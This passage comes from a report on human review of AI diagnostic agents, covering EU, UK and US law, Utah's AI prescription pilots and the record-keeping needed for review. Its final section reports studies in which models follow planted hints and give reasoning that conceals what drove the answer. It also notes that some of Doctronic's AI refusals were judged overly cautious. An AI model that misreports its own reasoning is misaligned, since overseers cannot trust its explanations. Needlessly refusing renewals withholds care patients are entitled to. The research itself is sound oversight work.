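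Emergency triage is the most likely exception, because Annex III lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". It is unsettled whether this includes a triage tool that also diagnoses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) put triage systems that qualify as medical devices under Annex I if they meet its conditions, and leave other triage systems under Annex III. The draft's emergency department example is a tool that prioritises patients without diagnosing them. If a system can fall under only one of the two annexes, adding diagnosis to a triage tool would remove the patient's right to an explanation.

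The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), reads the draft differently and concludes that both routes apply at once. The draft's statement that such devices "shall also be classified as high-risk" under the device route supports this reading. It also fits Article 86 better, since the right to an explanation depends on whether Annex III lists the system. Osborne Clarke adds that some systems that sort patients by stage of disease, using signals such as their gait, might fall under Annex III because the draft treats them as biometric categorisation. Patients might therefore have a right to an explanation when an agent analyses their heart tracings but not when one reads their X-rays. The guidelines are only a draft and will not be binding.

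Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, which include most diagnostic devices. It did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right it grants covers only systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules don't apply until December 2027, so patients may be unable to use that right before then.

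Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent may lose the exemption fairly soon if its maker keeps replacing the underlying language model. Eglovitch reports that the Commission has also proposed moving the AI requirements for medical devices into device law, so hospitals may face the 2028 duties in a different form.

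### The United Kingdom's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards.

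The more permissive rules make little difference to diagnostic agents, because they don't extend to health data. Under Article 22B, an operator that uses health data still needs either the patient's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest plus a contract or law that makes the automated decision necessary or permissible. Article 22C then requires the operator to tell the patient about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards normally apply even when a law authorises the decision, so British patients have a firmer right on this point than patients in the EU.

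The Act also deals more directly with sign-off in name only. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so patients whose physician releases orders in bulk would probably keep their right to human intervention. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, but ministers can define it in regulations. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for these regulations. The UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation on its own guidance in March 2026.

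### What the FDA requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An agent that gives its diagnosis directly to a patient doesn't qualify for this exemption. Human review can therefore help exempt a product from FDA regulation, but the FDA doesn't require such review for the products it regulates.

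In 2018, IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, became the first device that the FDA authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It examines photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes, and staff in a primary care clinic can use it. If the software finds more than mild disease, the patient is referred to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the advice is to test again in twelve months.

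The FDA based its decision on a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, in which the software correctly identified 87.4% of those with the disease and 89.5% of those without it. The agency's conditions for this type of device include clinical testing, software validation, user training and labelling. They don't give the patient or the clinic a right to have a specialist review a negative result. Roughly one in eight people with the disease gets a negative result and may wait a year for the next test.

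### State laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the best-known American law that requires a human decision, but it covers health insurance, so it is only indirect evidence here. An insurer may use AI to help assess claims, but only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Patients don't have to ask for a human decision. The law doesn't apply when an agent wrongly tells someone she needs no care, because no claim reaches the insurer.

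Two less prominent laws apply more closely to diagnosis. California's AB 3030 covers clinics and other health providers that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Providers must state that AI produced the message and explain how to contact a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The law doesn't give patients a right to a new assessment, and it may not cover a technology company that sells an app directly to the public. In Texas, SB 1188 requires a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell patients about its use. These duties fall on the practitioner, and there may not be one when an autonomous agent makes the diagnosis.

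Colorado's new law comes closer to a general right of review. It replaces the state's 2024 AI law and will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). People will be able to request "meaningful human review and reconsideration" of certain important decisions, CFO Dive reports. For this right to apply, the technology only has to "materially influence" the decision, whereas California's privacy rules require it to "substantially replace" human decision-making, according to DLA Piper (2026). A patient in Colorado might therefore keep her right to review even if a physician took a real part in the decision, whereas she would probably lose it under the GDPR.

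The law covers healthcare, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure*, but it is unclear whether a diagnosis counts as a decision it covers. An agent that determines who gets an appointment seems more likely to be covered than one that only names a disease. The attorney general must issue detailed rules by the date the law takes effect. An operator that breaks the law will normally have 60 days to fix the violation before the attorney general can sue, so enforcement will come too late for anyone with an urgent condition.

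### Who is liable when a reviewer approves a mistake?

A physician who approves an agent's diagnosis generally takes on a duty of care to the patient. If the diagnosis is wrong, a court will usually ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have approved it with the same information. The physician isn't automatically liable because the patient was harmed, but she can't escape liability just by showing that the agent reached the same conclusion first. In the case of the woman with pain in her side, much would depend on whether a careful doctor would have noticed that nobody had asked about medicines. If the physician is an employee, her hospital or company will often have to pay the damages.

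The agent's maker may also be liable. The EU's new product liability directive explicitly covers software, and member states have to apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that a reviewer should have caught the defect.

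American law is less predictable, partly because courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Makers of drugs and devices can often meet their duty to warn about risks by warning the physician instead of the patient. That defence makes little sense for an agent that talks to patients with no physician present. The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses and carry insurance for them, but its policy does not bind the courts.

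These rules make it risky to add a reviewer only for appearance. A physician given thirty seconds per case may be legally responsible for errors she had no realistic chance of finding. An operator should specify in its contracts who insures her, and give her the time and access to the record that a careful doctor would need.

### The rights compared

| Rule | Who may ask | For what, and from whom | Does it reach a diagnosis? |
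|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | The patient | Human intervention, from the organisation running the agent | Probably, if no clinician took a real part |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The patient | Human intervention and information, from the organisation running the agent | Probably, on the same condition |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The person affected | An explanation, from the deployer | Mostly not, with a possible exception for emergency triage |
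| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Nobody | No request right; makers and deployers must provide oversight | Yes, from August 2028 for most diagnostic devices |
| FDA device rules (US) | Nobody | No right to human review | Yes |
| SB 1120 (California) | Nobody needs to | A qualified professional must make any refusal of care for the insurer | No |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | The person affected | Human review and reconsideration, from the organisation using the technology | Unclear; starts January 2027 |

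None of these rules clearly entitles anyone to have a qualified clinician promptly re-examine an agent's diagnosis. Nor do they give a relative, nurse or pharmacist their own right to request a re-examination. Access to one therefore depends on an operator offering it voluntarily or a regulator making it a condition of operating, as Utah has done in its agreements with individual companies.

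## How do Utah's pilots let patients and pharmacists call in a physician?

Utah allows a few companies to run medical AI under written agreements that specify when a physician must step in and who can ask for one. The first agreements cover prescription renewals. Renewing a prescription takes clinical judgement, because the patient's health may have changed since a doctor last saw her, but it doesn't require a diagnosis, so most of this evidence applies only indirectly to AI that diagnoses patients. In October 2026, the state approved its first pilots that involve diagnosis, including one for acne.

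Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive a state rule for one company for up to twelve months at a time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In medicine, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, which otherwise takes action against people who practise without a licence. Federal law still applies, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

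### Three ways to reach a physician

Doctronic runs a chatbot that answers health questions. Its contract with Utah dates from October 2025, and the state announced it in January 2026. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

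The AI first confirms the patient's identity, reads a photograph of her pill bottle or label, and checks the details against Surescripts, an electronic network of prescription records. It then asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, whether she has side effects, allergies or new symptoms, and whether she takes other medicines. It approves the renewal if her answers fit its guidelines, and otherwise has to pass her to a physician.

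The list includes several contraceptive pills, so suppose the woman with the pain in her side uses this service to renew hers. She can ask for a physician at any point, and Doctronic has to show her that option throughout the process. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that she doesn't have to give a reason and that patients in any active pilot can request a free consultation with a physician at any hour.

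The patient's pharmacist can also call in a physician. Doctronic has to label the renewal as coming from an AI and give pharmacists a direct way to reach its physicians. This lets a pharmacist act on signs the AI couldn't see, such as the patient struggling for breath at the counter.

Finally, the AI has to escalate on its own when a case is too complex, information conflicts, or the patient's condition suggests the medicine is causing a complication. If a woman who takes a combined pill mentions that she is breathless, that should meet the last condition. The agreement doesn't define "too complex". It also gives her sister no way to call in a physician herself, and it sets no deadline for answering a patient or pharmacist, although it promises immediate attention for urgent cases that the software identifies.

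Doctronic must log every decision point and keep the log available for review, so a physician could check, for example, whether the AI had asked about new symptoms. But the agreement doesn't specify what an entry must contain or who may read it. It also exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to make medical records available to patients. So although the woman can get a physician to look at her case, she has no clear right to see the facts the AI relied on.

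### From sign-off to sampling

For the first 250 patients, a Doctronic physician reviews and signs off on each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

A physician is named on every prescription, including those she has never seen. The agreement protects her from state discipline for merely being the named prescriber, but an injured patient can still sue.

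Doctronic has to report each month how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how many of each were reviewed by physicians, and how often the physicians agreed with the AI. Its contract with the state lists this rate of agreement as a benchmark for leaving the first phase but sets no minimum. The state therefore has a lot of discretion in deciding whether the rate is high enough, and the company can argue that it is.

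Under a later agreement, Legion Health's AI renews maintenance medicines for conditions such as depression and anxiety. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, several "hard stops" require the AI to pass a patient to a human clinician immediately if the patient asks for one, or if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, or signs of mania or pregnancy. Physicians review the first 250 cases before the prescription goes out and must agree with the AI in more than 98% of them, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree in more than 99%, which allows at most nine.

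### What a clean record can prove

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the AI's true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero, because a fairly rare error may not have come up yet.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually find an upper limit for *p* by setting this expression equal to 0.05. For small *p*, the answer is very close to 3/*n*, which is why this is called the rule of three. With 250 cases, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. An AI that made a serious error in 1.2% of renewals would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record in this phase.

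The same reasoning works when there are a few bad cases, although the arithmetic is longer.

| Result of the review | Rate observed | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| No serious errors in 250 cases | 0% | 1.2% |
| No serious errors in 1,250 cases | 0% | 0.24% |
| 4 disagreements in 250 cases (Legion's limit) | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 9 disagreements in 1,000 cases (Legion's limit) | 0.9% | 1.6% |

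A rate of 0.24% means 24 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often doctors make such errors when they renew prescriptions, and the Doctronic pilot has no comparison group to measure this.

These limits also depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong, such as that later patients will resemble earlier ones. Spread over 190 medicines, 250 patients is little more than one per medicine, and since most people will ask for the common ones, some medicines may reach the second phase without anyone having tested them. The state has since changed this rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move.

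The AI also has to stay the same for its past record to be a good guide to its errors. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That may be a good idea, but a clean record from before the change would be little evidence about any errors the change introduced.

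The physicians also have to notice every serious error. If they miss half of them, they could find none in 250 cases even if the true rate were about 2.4%.

The number of cases reviewed in the second phase matters for the same reason. Fierce Healthcare describes the phase as a check on 10% of cases, but under the agreement, physicians review all 1,000. If they checked only 100, the total reviewed would be 350 cases instead of 1,250, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.86% instead of 0.24%.

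### Agreeing with a physician and being right

Doctronic's results for the first five months, published in May 2026, show how much an agreement rate depends on the counting method. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal was appropriate.

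The 97% figure is higher mainly because, when the first physician hesitated, a second one could still side with the AI. No second physician seems to have reviewed the cases that the first one approved, though a second might have objected to some of them. Neither figure would meet Legion's 98% threshold.

The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of these refusals and considered the rest overly cautious. Across approvals and refusals, physicians agreed with the AI roughly 85% of the time, which is lower than either headline number. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the decisions. The state has begun an independent review.

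The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so even perfect agreement would not reveal a question the AI should have asked but didn't.

Judging an AI by how often it agrees with clinicians can also make it look worse than it is. In its application to the state, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, which tested diagnosis directly. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits. Experts who examined the mismatches preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36.1% of them, or about 34 of 95. An operator who counted every mismatch as the AI's mistake would train it to copy some of the clinicians' errors.

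A better measure is how much harm each disagreement could have caused. Doctronic has rated its disagreements this way on a published scale. About three months after launch, the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents by then. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

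### The licensing board's objections

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, complained that it had learned of the pilot only after launch. On clinical grounds, it argued that a refill is an occasion to reassess the patient, when a prescriber has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the medicine still works, and whether it now interacts with something else. Without this reassessment, the board warned, patients might stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

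The state refused the next day. Its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026), said the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The AI also had to ask about side effects, interactions and effectiveness, and patients still had to see a physician at regular intervals. The state added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

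The main argument in this reply holds only during the first phase, and the pilot is meant to find out whether the state can safely leave that phase. Two weeks later, the state conceded part of the board's clinical point in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received, but it doesn't reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure or recent diagnoses by other doctors. The state also accepted in the memorandum that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot mainly covers.

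Even so, the office decided not to require access to a patient's full record. Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills from dispensing records alone, and doctors covering for a colleague often approve queued requests without looking closely at each patient. An estimated 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people who need the service most. The office recommended that the AI encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and that it note the reason if they decline.

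Comparing the AI with ordinary practice is a fair way to judge whether it makes renewals more dangerous than they are now. It is a weaker answer to the board's objection, which applies equally to a doctor who approves dozens of refills in one short sitting.

The criticism changed the pilot. For certain medicines that prevent clots, the office proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before each renewal, and that any "yes" answer go to a physician. Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide, a heart rhythm medicine that had worried members of the medical and pharmacy boards. A licensing board working group now comments on proposals before the state approves them.

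### The pilots since October 2026

Fierce Healthcare reported that physicians were still reviewing every Doctronic renewal about seven months into the partnership. Doctronic's first twelve-month term ran until October 2026, and the pilot could continue after that only if the state extended it. Until the second phase, the agreement does not require Doctronic to measure how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and the first results, as Fierce Healthcare describes them, include no figure for either group. These rates are the most important missing data for anyone designing such a request system.

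Utah added three pilots in early October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions under the same general rules as Doctronic and Legion. Physicians will review each renewal at first, and pharmacists will have a direct line. Expect Fitness assesses patients and plans exercises for pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's AI diagnoses mild forms of acne and prescribes treatment for them, which makes it the closest of Utah's prescribing pilots to a diagnostic agent.

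Nolla's AI may prescribe only low-risk medicines applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. Doctronic's terms had stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the office proposed deleting that clause in its May memorandum.

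| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews about 190 common medicines | Renews psychiatric maintenance medicines | Diagnoses and treats mild acne |
| Review before issue | One physician; 250 prescriptions in each medicine group | One physician; 250 requests | Two physicians; hundreds of cases |
| Mark for advancing | None in the original agreement | Above 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
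| Review after issue | All renewals for the next 1,000 patients | The next 1,000 requests, with above 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Long-term review | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month | At least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

Nolla's agreement threshold is lower than Legion's, but two independent physicians have to approve each prescription in the first stage. Their decisions could show how often physicians agree with each other, and a 95% threshold is hard to interpret without knowing that. If two physicians agree on only 90% of acne cases, an AI can't be expected to match both of them 95% of the time.

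The requirement of no missed hard stops may be less strict than it sounds. In a made-up example, physicians review 300 cases, but only 15 of the patients are pregnant or have another reason for a hard stop. If the AI catches all 15, its true miss rate could still be as high as 18%, because only those 15 cases test whether it misses hard stops.

Nolla's agreement also requires the company to report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to reviewing every case. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state brought in outside evaluators along with the new pilots, so the companies' physicians will not be the only ones checking.

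According to the state, the first-stage review at Nolla covers the prescriptions that the AI writes. If the AI tells a patient that the rash on her face is not acne, the two physicians have no prescription to approve, and she may have to ask for a physician herself.

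## What must the agent record so that any single conclusion can be re-examined?

A physician who reviews a conclusion at a patient's request has to see how the agent reached it. Doctronic's agreement with Utah doesn't specify what a log entry must contain, but a diagnostic agent's entries need enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the case to check one conclusion without repeating the whole consultation.

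### An entry for every conclusion

An agent diagnosed viral pleurisy in the woman with the pain in her side but never asked about her contraceptive pill. The table shows a possible entry for the agent's first conclusion, which was false.

| Item | Entry | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | No risk factors for a clot | Dispute this statement alone |
| Evidence and its source | Patient's answers: no injury, no recent travel, no past clots. Medicines: not asked. Prescription record: not opened | Go back to the source and see the gaps |
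| Alternatives rejected | "Risk factors present": no answer supported it | Judge whether the agent dismissed it too easily |
| Confidence | 90% | Compare it with how often such conclusions turn out to be right |
| Earlier conclusions it rests on | None | Trace an error back to where it began |
| Versions | The exact model, and the guideline it applied | Find other patients whom the same version assessed |
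| Time | 3 March, 18:07 | Work out what the agent could have known by then |

The most useful detail in this entry is "not asked". Many forms treat an empty box as a "no", as this agent did, so the software should store "not asked" and "asked, and she said no" as different values.

The agent also needs to record the source of each fact. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, point out that clinicians can copy a diagnostic error from one progress note to the next until it looks like confirmed history. If the agent records "earlier clot, from a hospital letter of 2019" instead of just "earlier clot", a reviewer can look up the letter. A review article, *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, recommends that the outputs of diagnostic agents remain traceable to their sources, under version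 control and open to review by clinicians.

The software around the model should write as much of the entry as possible. It can automatically copy the time, the version, the patient's exact words and the raw test results. Only the model can supply the alternatives it rejected and its confidence, and a reviewer has less reason to trust those.

### When a reviewer overturns one entry

Each entry lists the earlier conclusions it rests on, so the entries form a dependency graph, with an arrow from each fact or conclusion to everything that relies on it. In the woman's case, arrows lead from "no risk factors" to the ranking of causes, and from there to the choice of an X-ray, the diagnosis and the advice to wait a week.

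Suppose her pharmacist reports the pill and a physician overturns the first entry. The operator's software and staff should then do the following:

1. Keep the old entry and add the correction beside it, with the reviewer's name, reason and time.
2. Follow the arrows and mark every conclusion downstream as unsettled, including on the patient's own screen.
3. Halt pending actions that rely on those conclusions, such as a summary about to go to her family doctor.
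4. Recompute the unsettled conclusions in order, starting with the earliest.
5. Tell everyone who acted on the old result what has changed.

An unsettled conclusion may still be correct. She may have viral pleurisy after all, but nobody should rely on that diagnosis until the agent or a physician has reconsidered it with the pill on record. Halting an action is not always safe either, so if the unsettled conclusion is the reason for an ambulance or an urgent scan, the action should go ahead unless a clinician stops it.

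The arrows should show what supports a conclusion, not just what happened earlier. The agent ordered the X-ray because of a faulty ranking, but the image still shows her lungs accurately, so it stays in the record. The conclusion the agent drew from the image needs to be re-examined.

In the fourth step, the software should leave the old diagnosis out of the text it gives to the model. When Linzmayer and Elhadad added one sentence to medical exam questions saying that a particular wrong option was correct, models chose that option 49% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. An old diagnosis of "viral pleurisy" left in the conversation could similarly influence the recomputed answer.

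The fifth step also requires each entry to list the people and systems that received the conclusion. Without that list, the operator can correct its own database while a copy of the old diagnosis stays in a hospital's files.

Some arrows may be missing, which is a harder problem. A language model normally receives the whole conversation as input for each step, so any earlier line could have influenced a later one, whether or not the model lists it. For steps that the model generates, the cautious default is to assume that every conclusion depends on everything before it. Some conclusions will then be recomputed unnecessarily, but that is less harmful than missing a clot. The arrows can be exact only where a step follows a fixed rule.

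### A worked example with a fixed rule

One such rule is the two-level Wells score, which doctors use to decide how to investigate a suspected clot in the lung. The pill carries no points in this score, so this example uses a different patient, a man who is short of breath, has a pulse of 110 and had a clot in his leg some years ago. The items and points come from *Suspected DVT*, a summary on clots in the leg and lung by NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England.

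| Item | Points if present | First count | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in the leg | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other diagnosis is less likely than a clot in the lung | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pulse above 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Immobile for more than 3 days, or surgery in the last 4 weeks | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Earlier clot in the leg or lung | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 | 0 | 0 |
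| Active or recently treated cancer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 4.5 |

If the patient scores 4 points or fewer, a clot is considered unlikely and the patient has a D-dimer blood test, which detects fragments of dissolving clots. If the test is negative, doctors look for another explanation. If the patient scores more than 4 points, a clot is considered likely and the patient needs an immediate CT scan of the lung arteries, or a blood thinner while waiting for one.

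The agent counts 3 points and orders the blood test, which comes back negative. It concludes that the man has no clot, diagnoses a chest infection and prepares a letter to his doctor. He reads the list of facts on his screen and says the agent missed his hernia operation two weeks ago. A reviewer confirms the date and corrects the entry.

The software marks five items as unsettled: the score, the "unlikely" category, the decision to rely on the blood test, the exclusion of a clot, and the diagnosis. It also holds back the letter. The new score is 4.5, which is above 4, so he needs the scan. Nobody has to dispute the diagnosis of a chest infection directly, because the arrows connect it to the item that was corrected.

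The blood test was accurate, and its result stays in the record, but it is no longer enough to rule out a clot. A negative result is less reassuring in someone who was more likely to have a clot to begin with. Suppose the test misses 5% of clots and gives a negative result in 40% of people without one (both figures are invented). The chance that he has a clot after a negative test is then 1.4% if 10% of patients like him have one, and 7.7% if 40% do.

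The evidence also has to be exact. If the patient in the example had the operation five weeks ago, he would get no points for it and the search would still end with the blood test. The separate score that NICE uses for clots in the leg counts major surgery from the past twelve weeks. The agent therefore needs to record the date of the operation, which works for both scores, because "recent surgery: yes" would be useless.

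One item in the table, worth 3 points, is a judgement. The agent gave it no points because it judged some other diagnosis to be at least as likely as a clot. A physician who disagreed would raise the total from 3 to 6 without any new fact about the patient. The best reason to record rejected alternatives is that without them a reviewer can check the arithmetic but not this judgement.

The entry has to name the guideline the agent applied, or a reviewer could mistake a difference between countries for an error. NICE last reviewed the underlying guideline in May 2026. A new American guideline uses a different threshold, allowing doctors to rule out a clot with a D-dimer test when they put its probability below 50%, according to Medical Dialogues' *AHA/ACC Guideline Updates*. A doctor in Boston might put this man's probability of a clot below 50% even with 4.5 points and accept the negative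 test.

### An interface that Google built

A complete record is of little use if a physician can't navigate it. Google's "clinician cockpit" is a good example of a working interface. It belongs to g-AMIE, a version of Google's conversational diagnostic system AMIE that questions patients but may not give them a diagnosis or advice. A physician must approve both, so g-AMIE isn't autonomous, but a reviewer of an autonomous agent would need much the same interface.

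The design came out of hour-long interviews with 10 outpatient physicians, who had between 6 and 30 years of experience, as Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. The patient's main complaint appears at the top of the screen. On the left is the full transcript of the conversation, which the physician can read but not change. In the middle is a note in four parts:

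- Subjective: what the patient reports, including history, medicines and allergies
- Objective: measurements, examination findings and test results
- Assessment: the diagnosis, or a list of possible ones
- Plan: tests, treatment, referrals and follow-up

A draft message to the patient is on the right. The physician can edit the draft and each part of the note. She can then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation with the patient if she thinks the evidence doesn't support the agent's findings.

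Doctors have used this four-part format, called a SOAP note, for decades. It separates the evidence in the first two parts from the inferences in the last two. With the transcript, a physician can check whether the patient said what the note attributes to him. g-AMIE also ends each conversation by summarising it and inviting the patient to correct it or add anything missing, such as a hernia operation he hadn't mentioned.

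Vedadi and colleagues do not list recomputation among the features. A physician who added the operation to the first part would presumably have to correct the assessment, the plan and the message by hand, and could miss one. The four parts also record the agent's conclusions as blocks of text, which is coarser than one entry per conclusion.

In Google's simulated consultations with actors, the agent's notes were much wordier than the clinicians', so reviews took longer and physicians made edits to shorten the notes (Stutz and Harris, 2025, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*). A few of the agent's notes also contained invented details, about as often as the clinicians misremembered things. An operator should therefore store everything but show the reviewer only the disputed conclusion, its evidence and whatever depends on it, with the rest one click away.

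### Is the displayed reasoning what produced the answer?

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. This text can serve as the record only if it is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what caused the answer. But a model could settle on pleurisy because the word "viral" appeared earlier and then write a plausible argument about breathing and pain.

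Tests on medical questions give good reason to doubt that a model's stated reasoning shows what its answer depends on. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each reasoning step, the model had to quote the part of the question it relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

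This doesn't prove that the models didn't use the other 90%. An exam question often contains several clues to the same disease, and a good doctor could still get the answer without one of them. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

Their second test, which is harder to dismiss, added a hint that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. In most of these explanations, a physician would have found a medical argument for the wrong disease and no sign that the answer came from the hint.

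In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed a clinical detail in the question, for instance from "acute" to "chronic" or from "reports fever" to "does not report fever". In 72.9% of cases across eleven open models, the reasoning didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same. One model, asked about chronic mountain sickness, still reasoned about the acute kind. Deleting, reordering or altering reasoning steps also barely changed the accuracy of most of the fourteen models tested.

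An unchanged answer was usually acceptable, since two clinicians found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of the edited questions they checked. It is more worrying that the reasoning so rarely reflected the new fact. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that the text doesn't drive the answer. This is a weaker charge than calling it unfaithful, because decorative text needn't misdescribe what does drive the answer. Most of the models were small and some are now old, and a multiple-choice question may need little reasoning if the answer was in the model's training data. The 72.9% shouldn't be applied directly to a diagnostic agent that has to wait for a blood test before its next step, because that is a different kind of task.

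Which text the reviewer reads matters a great deal. Linzmayer and Elhadad compared the full reasoning trace, which the model writes first, with the explanation in its final response. Misleading sentences they had planted appeared in 81% to 98% of the traces but in only 7% to 90% of the responses. Simply asserting a wrong answer influenced the models more than inventing clinical evidence did, but the responses mentioned the assertion less often. This fits the result of Afolabi and colleagues, who could see only what the companies' models displayed.

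An operator who can get the full trace should therefore store it. But the companies behind the leading models withhold it, including for GPT-5.4, the only closed model that Linzmayer and Elhadad tested. Operators therefore have reason to ask about access before choosing a model for a diagnostic agent.

Research outside medicine supports the same conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another study, researchers looked inside a model as it added 36 and 59. It partly relied on something like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size, but when they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one.

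Barez and colleagues note some researchers' objection that tests with planted hints exaggerate how unfaithful a model's displayed reasoning is. They also think reasoning may matter more to the answer on hard problems than on easy ones. They would keep displaying it because it helps people communicate with the model and monitor it, but they want evidence that it is faithful before anyone relies on it as an explanation. In their sample, 14 of 35 medical AI papers based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the displayed reasoning was faithful.

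### Agents that cite their evidence

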